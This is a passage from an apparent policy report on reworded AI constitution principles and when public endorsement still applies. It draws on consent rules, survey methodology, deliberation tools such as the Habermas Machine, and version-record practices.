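A developer can reach 85% accuracy here without a model, by using the simple guess. The predictor in the middle row is no more accurate than that guess, but it gets the overall share exactly right. The predictor in the last row is the least accurate, but it finds the most people who would reject the new text. A validation should therefore report all three measures. It should also include some participants who saw the original text twice, because people sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same, and a model can't be expected to predict those changes.

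Errors also need to be reported by group, since a predictor that has mainly learned average opinion can look accurate while being wrong about a minority. Suppose one opinion group has 90% of the participants and another has 10%, and 90% of each group endorse a principle. A rewording doesn't change agreement in the large group but cuts it to 60% in the small one. Overall agreement falls by only three points, which many developers would accept. The group-aware consensus falls from 0.81 to 0.54, well below the cut-off of 0.723 used in 2023. A predictor that missed the small group's reaction would still give 0.81.

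### Prediction as a screen

The best argument for prediction is that even a mediocre predictor would often add a check where developers now have none. Neither the 2023 experiment nor OpenAI's survey asked participants about the final wording. A predictor would only have to rank edits by how likely they are to lose support, not estimate agreement to within a few points, and the Baltimore simulation was best at ranking.

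Suppose a developer has 75 reworded principles, 15 of which would lose substantial support, and can put only 30 to a human vote. Choosing 30 at random would catch about six of the harmful edits. A screen that ranked 12 of them in its top 30 would catch twice as many but miss three. To estimate how often the screen misses harmful edits, the developer should also ask people about a random sample of the edits it passed. A sample of 10 from those 45 would have only about a 54% chance of including at least one of the three, so the developer would need to combine results from several rounds.

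Some edits should go to a human vote whatever the model predicts, including any that change a principle's force or scope. Predictions can also be a reason to hold a vote on other edits, for example when two predictors disagree, as the two prompts often did about people in Bowling Green.

Developers should be more careful about using a predictor to write the new text. If a model drafts 50 versions and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted agreement, that version may be the one whose appeal the predictor overestimates most. OpenAI's automated ranker carried a similar risk. Fish and colleagues, whose method depends on choosing among generated statements, advise developers to "trust, but verify" when the stakes are high, by letting participants vote on the results.

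## Going back to participants for renewed consent

The most direct way to find out whether people accept a reworded principle is to show it to them. Two research projects include such a step, in which people judge or correct a text that a language model has written on their behalf.

### Criticising a draft and judging the revision

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a small group might agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

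1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election decides which ones the group sees.
3. Members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements. Members rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

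In three rounds of testing with 1,692 people, the revised statement received between 64% and 68% of the final choices. People might prefer a later text just because they have put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that had not been given the criticisms. People ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms higher, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of the statements. This is good evidence that participants notice whether a revision responds to their criticisms.

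Choosing the revised statement over the earlier one is weaker evidence that participants endorse the revision. About a third of the final choices were for the earlier statement, and someone can prefer a revision to a draft while disliking both. The researchers also asked participants what best expressed their current view. Participants chose the final group statement in two-thirds of cases and their own original opinion in the other third.

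The criticisms gave people on the minority side more influence. They made up 29% of their groups on average, and by the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If a merger has dropped something a small group cared about, a developer would probably learn of it at this stage.

The method is hard to use for a model constitution because each group approves its own statement, while a constitution needs one text for everybody. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people representative of the UK population discussed the same nine questions, but they did so in small groups. Combining the groups' statements would produce a text that nobody had judged. Tessler and colleagues also tested the method only in groups of up to five, though they think it could in theory work with hundreds of people at once.

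The process also changes people's minds. The majority's lead within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change among people who only read each other's opinions. That may be a good result for a deliberation, but it makes the final vote hard to compare with an earlier one. If a panel accepts a reworded principle after such a discussion, the developer can't tell whether the members would have accepted it when they endorsed the original.

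### Confirming a card about one's own values

Moral graph elicitation asks people to approve a description of their own values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant talked to GPT-4 about how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to in such a situation, then wrote a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. The researchers report that 97% arrived at a card.

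Participants next read stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting network, called a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 links. Finally, the researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% of participants agreed that their value was in a fair position.

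This last step is valuable because few public consultations show people what became of their contribution. But participants judged a value's position, and its wording may have changed since they approved it. The researchers merged duplicate values, leaving 85 for 500 participants, so many people are presumably represented by a card that somebody else edited.

The interview can also move away from the subject a participant raised. GPT-4 steers people away from slogans and rules and towards what they attend to when they make a choice. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" becomes helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer could sincerely approve a card about wise mentors and still hold to the rule. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as anyone else to say that the values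 they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, but they could say so truthfully even if their card left out the rule they had started with.

### Whether approval of a fluent text is agreement

Both methods invite people to approve a polished text, which is likely to encourage acquiescence. The Habermas Machine's final vote reduces this risk somewhat, because a person who wants to be agreeable still has to choose between two statements. Polish may still affect that choice. In comparisons with human mediators, groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. The preference remained after correcting for length, but a confident tone is harder to correct for.

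People may also approve a statement for reasons other than believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the Habermas Machine's developers, defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". Tessler and colleagues had already acknowledged that someone might endorse a group statement because the process seemed fair. Such acceptance can be enough to settle a dispute, and it may be enough for a rule on AI behaviour too. But a developer should ask participants separately whether they can live with a statement and whether they believe it.

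*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. The practical danger for a drafter is that vaguer wording is the easiest way to win approval from people who disagree, but it only postpones the disagreement.

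A developer can measure how carefully people check a text by planting mistakes. Suppose 10% of values cards misstate the person's view, and people approve 95% of the accurate cards but also 60% of the faulty ones. Confirmation would then reduce the share of faulty cards only from 10% to about 6.6%. To estimate how often people approve faulty cards, the developer could change "rarely" to "never" on a few cards, count how many people object, and then explain the test and restore the correct text. If hardly anyone objects, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence that the cards are accurate.

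### When data protection and medical research require a new question

Two fields have often had to decide when an old agreement is no longer enough, and one of them is data protection. Under European rules, an organisation that relies on people's consent to use their data needs new consent if that use changes considerably. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly tells organisations in *What is valid consent* to refresh consent as their purposes or activities evolve. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds in *Consent under GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) that consent must be specific. A purpose as vague as "improving user experience" doesn't qualify, and people should be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. By that standard, a single vote on a whole constitution would be poor evidence that people accept each principle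 in it.

Medical research has more detailed rules because trials often change while patients are taking part. *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) contains recommendations from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary. US regulations don't mention "re-consent", but they require researchers to pass on significant new findings that may affect a person's willingness to continue. The committee suggests asking whether a reasonable person would consider the information important. A newly discovered risk or a longer study would normally count, but raising the age limit for new recruits from 60 to 70 would not, because it doesn't affect people already enrolled. International ethical guidelines, which the committee quotes, require renewed consent after any "substantive change in the conditions or procedures of the research".

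Some researchers prefer *dynamic consent*, in which participants use an online platform to follow the research and change their permissions whenever they like. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* describes one such system in Queensland, Australia. A similar platform could let a public panel see each proposed edit to a constitution and vote on it without a new round of recruitment.

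In both fields, the test is whether a change is material, meaning that it could reasonably affect a person's decision to agree. Changing a principle from "should be respectful" to "most respectful" would count as material.

The test works better for new facts than for changes in wording. Any patient can see why a risk of liver damage matters. But a reasonable person might well think it trivial to replace "assistance to the poor" with "welfare" in a survey, even though the change greatly affects people's answers. A developer can therefore use the test to find edits that clearly need a new vote, but shouldn't assume that all other edits can go without one.

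Who applies the test also matters. The clinical trials guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonises standards for medicines, requires an ethics committee to approve revised consent materials in advance. Only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. At AI companies, the people who decide that an edit is only a clarification usually wrote it themselves.

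### Where the comparison with consent breaks down

A patient's consent protects that patient, and people who share their data can withdraw permission. The EDPB requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and the organisation must then stop the processing that relied on it. Participants in a public consultation can't block a rule by withdrawing their support, because their votes help to estimate what a population thinks and the rule will apply to millions of people who never voted. With about 139 votes on a statement, as in the 2023 experiment, one participant who no longer agrees lowers agreement by about 0.7 percentage points.

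Copying the rules on withdrawing consent could even mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 people endorse a principle, then ten of the 80 reject its new wording while everyone else keeps the same view. Agreement has fallen to 70%. If the developer deletes the ten people's answers, as it might if they had withdrawn consent to the use of their data, agreement appears to be 70 out of 90, or 78%, which hides most of the drop. The developer should instead count the ten as opponents of the new wording.

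Part of the comparison still holds. A developer that announces that a thousand members of the public agreed to its principles is relying on those people's authority. It has no right to do that for a sentence they rejected or never saw, even if a majority would support the sentence in a new poll.

### A French climate convention and an Irish referendum

Governments have also rewritten what randomly selected citizens proposed. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people, who made 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but the government's climate bill weakened several of them. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours.

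The Convention met for the last time in February 2021 and marked the government's response out of ten. Members gave an average of 3.3 for how far the government had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to their goal of cutting emissions fairly by at least 40% by 2030. The marks covered the response as a whole, so they don't show which rewordings the members minded most. People who have spent months on a set of proposals may also judge changes more harshly than outsiders would. The marks made it difficult for the government to present the bill as what the citizens had asked for, but the bill still became law that August.

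Ireland put a reworded proposal to the whole electorate. In 2021, a citizens' assembly on gender equality recommended replacing a passage in the constitution about women's duties in the home with text obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's amendment instead said that the state would "strive to support" the care that family members give one another. This changed the obligation to an aspiration and left out care outside the family. About 74% of voters rejected the amendment in a referendum on 8 March 2024.

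It is unclear whether the assembly's wording would have passed. Some opponents thought the amendment offered carers and disabled people too little, but others had different objections, and voters rejected a second amendment, on the definition of the family, on the same day. The result does show that an assembly's approval is a poor predictor of the public vote once somebody has changed both the force and the scope of its proposal.

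### Original participants or a new sample

The French members could say whether the bill was faithful to their proposals, while the Irish voters could say only whether they wanted the amendment. A developer who rewords a principle can likewise return to the original participants or ask a new sample. Only the original participants can say whether their endorsements apply to the new wording. A new sample is better for finding out whether the public supports the reworded principle now, because the original participants may have aged, learned a lot about AI or grown attached to their own phrases.

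Original participants are also hard to find again. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* reports an attempt to get new consent from 1,833 people who had taken part in three lung cancer studies.

| Outcome | Share of the 1,833 people |
|---|---|
| Consented | 42.3% |
| Could not be located | 37.0% |
| Promised to return the form but never did | 13.7% |
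| Refused | 5.3% |
| Too ill to respond | 1.6% |

Among those who gave a definite answer, 89% consented, but the true figure could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone else would have refused, to 95%, if everyone else would have agreed. The researchers were more likely to reach women, white participants and people over 50, so the people they found didn't represent the original group. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* cites two long-running studies that did better, losing 13% and 14% of their participants when they asked for new consent, and warns that each further request would add to the losses.

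OpenAI brought back 685 of the roughly 1,000 people in its 2025 survey. In an exercise like the one in 2023, where only a hundred or so participants had endorsed a typical principle, the same rate of return would bring back about 70 people per principle. If 80% of them accepted the new wording, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, before allowing for any difference between the people who returned and those who didn't.

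A developer should therefore ask both groups whenever the edit is important and the developer has the budget. If the original participants reject the new text but a new sample accepts it, the rule may still be good, but the developer can no longer attribute it to the first panel. If the new sample rejects the text but the original participants accept it, the original participants may have learned something in the consultation that newcomers lack, or they may simply trust the process they took part in. Giving a second new sample the briefing that the original participants received would help separate these explanations.

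One easy precaution is to ask participants at the start for permission to contact them again. *Documenting participant Consent in archival records* describes a cancer biobank, a store of tissue samples for research, whose early consent forms didn't routinely include this request. When staff later found that proof of consent was missing for some patients, contacting them again was often impractical.

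### Keeping the burden small

Putting all 75 principles of the 2023 constitution through the Habermas Machine would take each participant nearly 19 hours, at 15 minutes per question. Few people would finish, and those who did would be unusually interested in AI. But people who receive too many shorter requests stop reading them and click whatever makes them go away. SACHRP recommends choosing the least burdensome method that suits the change, and advises against making people initial every page of a revised form after each minor edit.

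A developer can follow that advice by collecting edits and asking each person about only a few of them at fixed intervals. Minor corrections could go into a notice that requires no answer. The developer should ask about each important edit separately, because people who like four changes and strongly dislike the fifth will probably approve all five if asked about them together.

*Habermolt* (2026) makes a more radical proposal to have AI representatives deliberate in people's place. It notes that tools like the Habermas Machine speed up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion evolves. Representatives would remove most of that burden. However, a representative's acceptance of a reworded principle is only a prediction that the person would accept it, like the predictions Fish and colleagues used, so the person would still have to confirm it.

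### What to show participants

Medical practice offers a good starting point. ICH says that new information should be clearly identified in revised consent materials, and one of the formats SACHRP lists is the old document with every change marked. For a principle, it would make sense to proceed in this order:

1. Show the new text alone and ask whether the person accepts it as a rule.
2. Show the old text beside it, with the changes marked.
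3. Show example replies, including a case in which the two texts favour different ones.
4. Give the developer's reason for the change and the best objection to it.
5. Ask again, and let people choose the new text, the old one or neither.

For the principle about respect, the third step could use the two replies about a doomed business plan. Reading them might change the mind of someone who saw nothing wrong with "most respectful". The examples need as much care as the text, because a developer could make almost any edit look harmless by choosing easy cases. To guard against this, the developer could let critics of the edit choose half of the examples.

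The developer's reason for changing the wording is the part of the request most likely to influence participants improperly. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story from GPT-4 could sway their participants, and a well-written justification could have the same effect. To check for this, the developer can ask participants to vote before it explains anything and again afterwards. If acceptance rises from 60% to 85%, the developer can withhold its reason from a random half of the next group to see whether the examples or the argument caused the increase.

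### What silence means

The EDPB does not accept silence, inactivity, pre-ticked boxes or scrolling through a page as consent to data processing. Medical research is sometimes more lenient. SACHRP accepts that people who keep coming to study visits after receiving new information may be showing that they still consent. People who answered a survey about AI have no visits to attend, so their silence is not evidence that they still consent.

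Biobanks disagree about how to seek re-consent. In a survey of 21 of them, *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* found that 71.4% considered re-consent necessary, but some preferred written consent or an explicit yes by email or post, while others would notify people and continue unless they objected. For biobanks that hold samples taken from children, the weakest policy that *When Children Become Adults* considers is to let people withdraw but never contact them. The paper argues that people can't exercise that right if they don't know they are in the biobank. A developer that posted an updated constitution on its website and took the lack of complaints from past participants as approval would be doing much the same.

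People rarely change their answer unprompted, even when they know they can. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* cites an Italian study with dynamic consent in which only 22 of about 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, which suggests that people soon stopped thinking about the matter, though most may have been content with their choices. The researchers note that participants do review their decisions when prompted.

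The safest course is to record a missing reply as unknown. The person's endorsement of the old text remains valid, but the developer doesn't have their endorsement of the new one. If 500 of 1,000 original participants reply and 400 of them accept the new wording, the developer should report all three numbers, because acceptance in the whole group could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

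## Recording versions of questions, answers and principles

A developer that reports "400 of the 500 people who replied accept the new wording" should be able to show an outsider the exact text those people read. Nobody will remember that text after a few years and several edits. A *version record* preserves it by linking each principle to the text people judged, their answers and every later edit.

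### What to store

| Item | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Exact text of the question and the principle, in each language | A translation can change what people agree to |
| Response options | A "pass" button can lower agreement without anybody objecting |
| Alternatives, examples and briefing shown | They can matter more than the wording |
| Order of the questions | The previous statement can change which exceptions people assume |
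| Date and sample | A later poll is comparable only if it draws on similar people |
| Counts for every answer, by group | An average can hide one group's rejection |
| Every edit, with its author, date and reason | Reviewers need the reason to judge whether the edit went further than intended |
| Each model trained on the text | An endorsement says nothing about a model trained on another version |

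The developer should also keep each person's answers together, under a code instead of a name, because totals can't show how many individual endorsements remain valid when the wording changes. It can store contact details separately and publish only the counts.

Discarded statements are worth keeping too. The 2023 moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as impossible, but an agent that can send email could follow it. A developer with a full record could now put that statement to a vote.

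### Running old and new questions side by side

Long-running surveys avoid many of these problems by keeping their wording the same. The General Social Survey still uses the word "welfare" with some respondents because changing it would break the time series, even though its directors have known since the 1980s how much that word affects answers. When a survey has to change its wording, careful organisations run both versions for a while.

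The US government ran old and new questions side by side before it changed the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of the official unemployment rate. Interviewers used to begin by asking what a person had been doing for most of the previous week, such as working or keeping house, which could miss somebody with a few hours of paid work. The new questionnaire, introduced in January 1994, asked directly about work for pay or profit. From July 1992 to December 1993, officials tested it on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month. Over one year of the trial, the new version gave an unemployment rate of 7.6% and the regular survey gave 7.1%.

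After the switch, officials reversed the arrangement and gave the separate sample the old questions until May 1994. Two government economists, Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller, then analysed both periods and concluded that the new questionnaire had made no statistically significant difference to the overall rate. Most of the half-point gap apparently came from the sample, not the questions. A developer that tries a new wording on a new panel could make the same mistake of attributing a difference between samples to the wording, so it has good reason to give each wording to a random half of one panel. It could also keep showing the old text to a small part of every later panel, to distinguish changes in opinion from the effects of new wording.

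Survey archives have a standard way of recording such changes. The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) maintains a format for describing survey data, DDI Lifecycle, in which every question can have its own identifier and version number. An archivist who changes the wording creates a new version and can add the reason and the person responsible. The format stores a question's place in the questionnaire separately from its text, so two surveys can share a question but ask it at different points. A developer could use this format almost unchanged for the public's side of the record, but would still have to decide whether two versions of a question mean the same thing.

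### Deciding which edits need a new review

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has rules for that decision. They sort edits to the text of a finished standard into four classes:

1. Repairs that leave the text as it was, such as fixing a broken link.
2. Changes of wording that don't affect what a reasonable implementer, someone building software to the standard, would do.
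3. Corrections that do affect this but add no new feature.
4. New features.

Only changes in the third and fourth classes need a new technical review. W3C also excludes an edit from the second class if it resolves an ambiguity, because software written under the other reading would no longer comply. It also excludes an edit if there is doubt or disagreement about whether a requirement has changed.

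W3C's rule is stricter than OpenAI's practice in 2025. The edit on political content settled which of two readings was right, so the rule would have required a review, even though OpenAI classed the edit as a clarification.

But W3C's test concerns what software must do. A loaded word such as "welfare" can reduce support for a principle without changing the behaviour it requires, so a procedure for public endorsements needs another class for edits that could change how people feel about the text.

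### What the change logs record

OpenAI gives the current Model Spec a dated web address. When it released the source text on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, it planned to publish new versions there regularly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, adds the rewrite of October 2026. Anyone can therefore find out roughly what changed and when.

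Finding out which changes came from the public is harder. In its note for September 2025, OpenAI attributes "several other improvements" to its survey without naming them. A reader can identify the edit on political content by finding the company's announcement of the survey and matching the two documents by hand. OpenAI also released the survey data, so an outsider could in principle link the changes to the survey results. The company is much better placed to do this because it knows which drafts its reviewers changed and why.

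A log can also describe an edit accurately without making its importance obvious. The September 2025 update added principles for agents, including one on minimising irreversible side effects and telling people about them. Mowshowitz quotes a later log entry recording that this became "a user-level principle", which users can explicitly override. It had previously been at root level, where no user could override it. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no functional difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, but a panel that had endorsed the principle as a firm rule would have good reason to want a say.

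The labels used to describe changes also matter. In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that this included whole sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Someone who saw only the words "style guidance" in a release note would probably not have looked further. OpenAI says published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit", and such a broad label weakens that constraint.

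Anthropic dates its constitution and names the lead authors. The company reports no public vote on the text, so a log would have no endorsements to link to. The 2023 experiment still has the best published record of how votes became principles, despite the error in its table of mergers, but it produced a research model. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a record has to include both the date and the models a text covers.

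The link between the text and the model is even weaker. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the new version. Even if they did, outsiders would struggle to check which model they were using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer model names that include a date or other version label, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

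None of the nine published enough for an outsider to match a model's response to the safety evaluation of that exact model. One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so individual scores are open to dispute. The overall finding is firmer, because the researchers searched for a counterexample and found none. Companies can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so a record that covered only training would miss these changes.

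### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal that combines these practices and does not describe any developer's current policy. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists even on writing such documents.

| Kind of edit | Example | What the developer does | Label for the new text |
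|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "recieve" becomes "receive" | Logs the edit | Endorsed |
| Rephrasing | The two halves of a sentence change places | Asks independent readers to look for a difference in meaning | Derived from endorsed text |
| Tone or format | "Give unwanted moral advice" becomes "preach" | Runs a split ballot | Derived from endorsed text, with the result |
| Force, scope or alternatives | "Never" becomes "rarely" | Holds a new vote | Not tested, until the vote |
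| New subject | A rule for chatbots now covers household robots | Holds a fresh consultation, where people can propose their own rules | Not tested, until then |

The independent readers shouldn't know why the developer wants the edit. They look for one situation in which the old and new texts would require different behaviour. If any of them finds one, the edit moves down the table to the row for force and scope. It also moves if there is doubt about whether such a situation exists, which is the rule W3C follows.

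Every comparison should be with the last text people endorsed, not with the previous draft. Otherwise, five edits that each lower support by four points could all pass a test that allows a five-point drop, and support would fall by 20 points without anyone noticing.

An endorsement should also expire, perhaps two years after the vote, as the choices of Frazier's proposed council would. The developer could then keep the principle but would have to change its label to something like "endorsed in 2026, not renewed" until it asked the public again.

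Two years may be too long if the technology changes first. Abraham and Bucknall propose that new capabilities, drift in a model's behaviour and changes to a system's components should each be able to trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. The same events could trigger a review of the principles. A reviewer would ask of each principle whether the model can now do something that voters are unlikely to have had in mind. OpenAI already lists new capabilities among the usual reasons for editing its Spec, so its staff must be doing part of this work. They would also need to review the principles whose wording nobody plans to change.

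### One principle in three versions

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer asks 1,000 people about an AI agent that can shop for its users. The sample contains two opinion groups, of 600 and 400 people.

| Version | Text | Evidence (invented) | Label | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The AI should ask before it spends a user's money." | 90% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller one agree | Endorsed | "88% of 1,000 people agreed with this sentence." |
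| 2 | "Before it spends a user's money, the AI should ask." | Three independent readers find no difference in meaning | Derived from endorsed text | "We rephrased a sentence that 88% of 1,000 people endorsed." |
| 3 | "Before it makes an unusually large purchase with a user's money, the AI should ask." | None yet | Not tested | "Our staff adapted this from a public rule. Nobody has voted on it." |

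The developer wrote version 2 only to match the sentence order of the neighbouring rules. An earlier draft said that the AI should "get permission", but one reader thought of a user who doesn't reply. Under version 1, an agent that had asked and heard nothing might go ahead, and under the draft it could not. The developer could have put the draft to a vote, but it only wanted a tidier sentence, so it dropped the draft.

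The developer wrote version 3 because users complained about having to confirm every bus ticket. Version 3 lets the agent make small purchases without asking, which version 1 ruled out, so the 88% endorsement no longer applies, even though the change may well improve the product and many of the original voters might welcome it.

In a new vote with the same mix of groups, 80% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one accept version 3. The developer can label it "endorsed" and report that 74% of 1,000 people agreed. But if the developer selects rules by group-aware consensus with the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, version 3 fails with a score of 0.52, whereas version 1 passed with 0.765. The developer would then have to keep version 2 or try another draft, perhaps one that lets users set their own limit.

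A year later, the agent becomes able to take out loans in a user's name. Version 2 hasn't changed, but it's unclear whether a loan counts as spending, and people who voted about shopping probably never considered debt. The developer should catch this in the capability review and would then hold a new vote on a rule that mentions borrowing.

### Cost, delay and bad wording that nobody can fix

Keeping the record is cheap, but split ballots with thousands of people are expensive. The procedure saves money by sending most edits to a log or a few readers, and it applies only to principles that a developer presents as the public's. A developer could avoid the expense by dropping that claim. That would be honest, but it would be a poor result if the rules for using public input led companies to stop asking for it. A regulator or foundation that values consultation might therefore have to pay for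 some of the tests.

Delay is a more serious objection for a text that changes often. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and a vote could take up much of that time. If a model starts giving dangerous replies to people in distress, the developer should not wait for a panel. It can adopt an edit today, mark it "not tested" and hold the vote afterwards, because the labels restrict only what it may claim.

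Critics could also say that the procedure protects bad sentences, because leaving a confusing rule alone takes no effort, while improving it may require a new vote. Survey organisations accept this drawback to keep their trends comparable, but a constitution needs clear rules more than it needs a long trend. The expiry date helps, since the developer has to go back to the public anyway and can offer a better sentence alongside the old one. Until then, it can use the clearer text labelled "not tested", although some companies would rather keep a poor rule that is labelled "endorsed".

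### Choosing the wording that polls best

A developer that wants a particular rule can poll several wordings and publish accurate figures for only the most popular one. This would help the developer even if the wording made no difference. If 80% of the public would endorse the rule under any of five wordings and the developer needs 83%, a poll of 300 people has about an 11% chance of reaching that figure. With five separate polls, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 44%. If the wording did affect support, the advantage would be larger.

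Registering the wordings in advance makes this harder. Before the vote, the developer would give an outside body every text it plans to test, along with the sample, the cut-off and the rule for choosing between versions. Afterwards it would publish all the results. If it fears that publishing this material early would influence voters, it can put the material in a file and publish only the file's *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single letter of the file. After the vote, it releases the file so that anyone can check that the code matches.

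Registration doesn't stop a developer from privately polling several wordings and registering the one that gets the most agreement. Some early testing is useful, because interviews can reveal that people misread a question. The developer should be free to choose wordings for clarity, but it should disclose any pilot that measured agreement. An auditor could ask the polling firm for a list of every question it ran for the developer. This would reveal most secret pilots, except those the developer ran itself.

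European rules give auditors a possible starting point. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies signing the code for general-purpose AI must describe their models' intended behaviour in reports. The description is meant to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate. It must cover a model's principles, how the model should prioritise them, topics it should refuse and the system prompt. These four items don't include where a principle came from, but adding a version record for any principle described as publicly endorsed would be a modest extension.

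Frazier and McMullan (2026) warn in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents conflicts with the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. Requiring developers to show evidence for claims about public support would leave the contents up to them. This requirement would probably be easier to defend in court, though American judges can also object to laws that force companies to disclose information.

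The auditor would need access to the model as well as the paperwork. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms restricting benchmarking or competitive uses of their models, which may discourage outside testing. They propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Without access to the model, an auditor could confirm what people voted for and how staff edited it, but would have to take the developer's word for which text the model was trained on.
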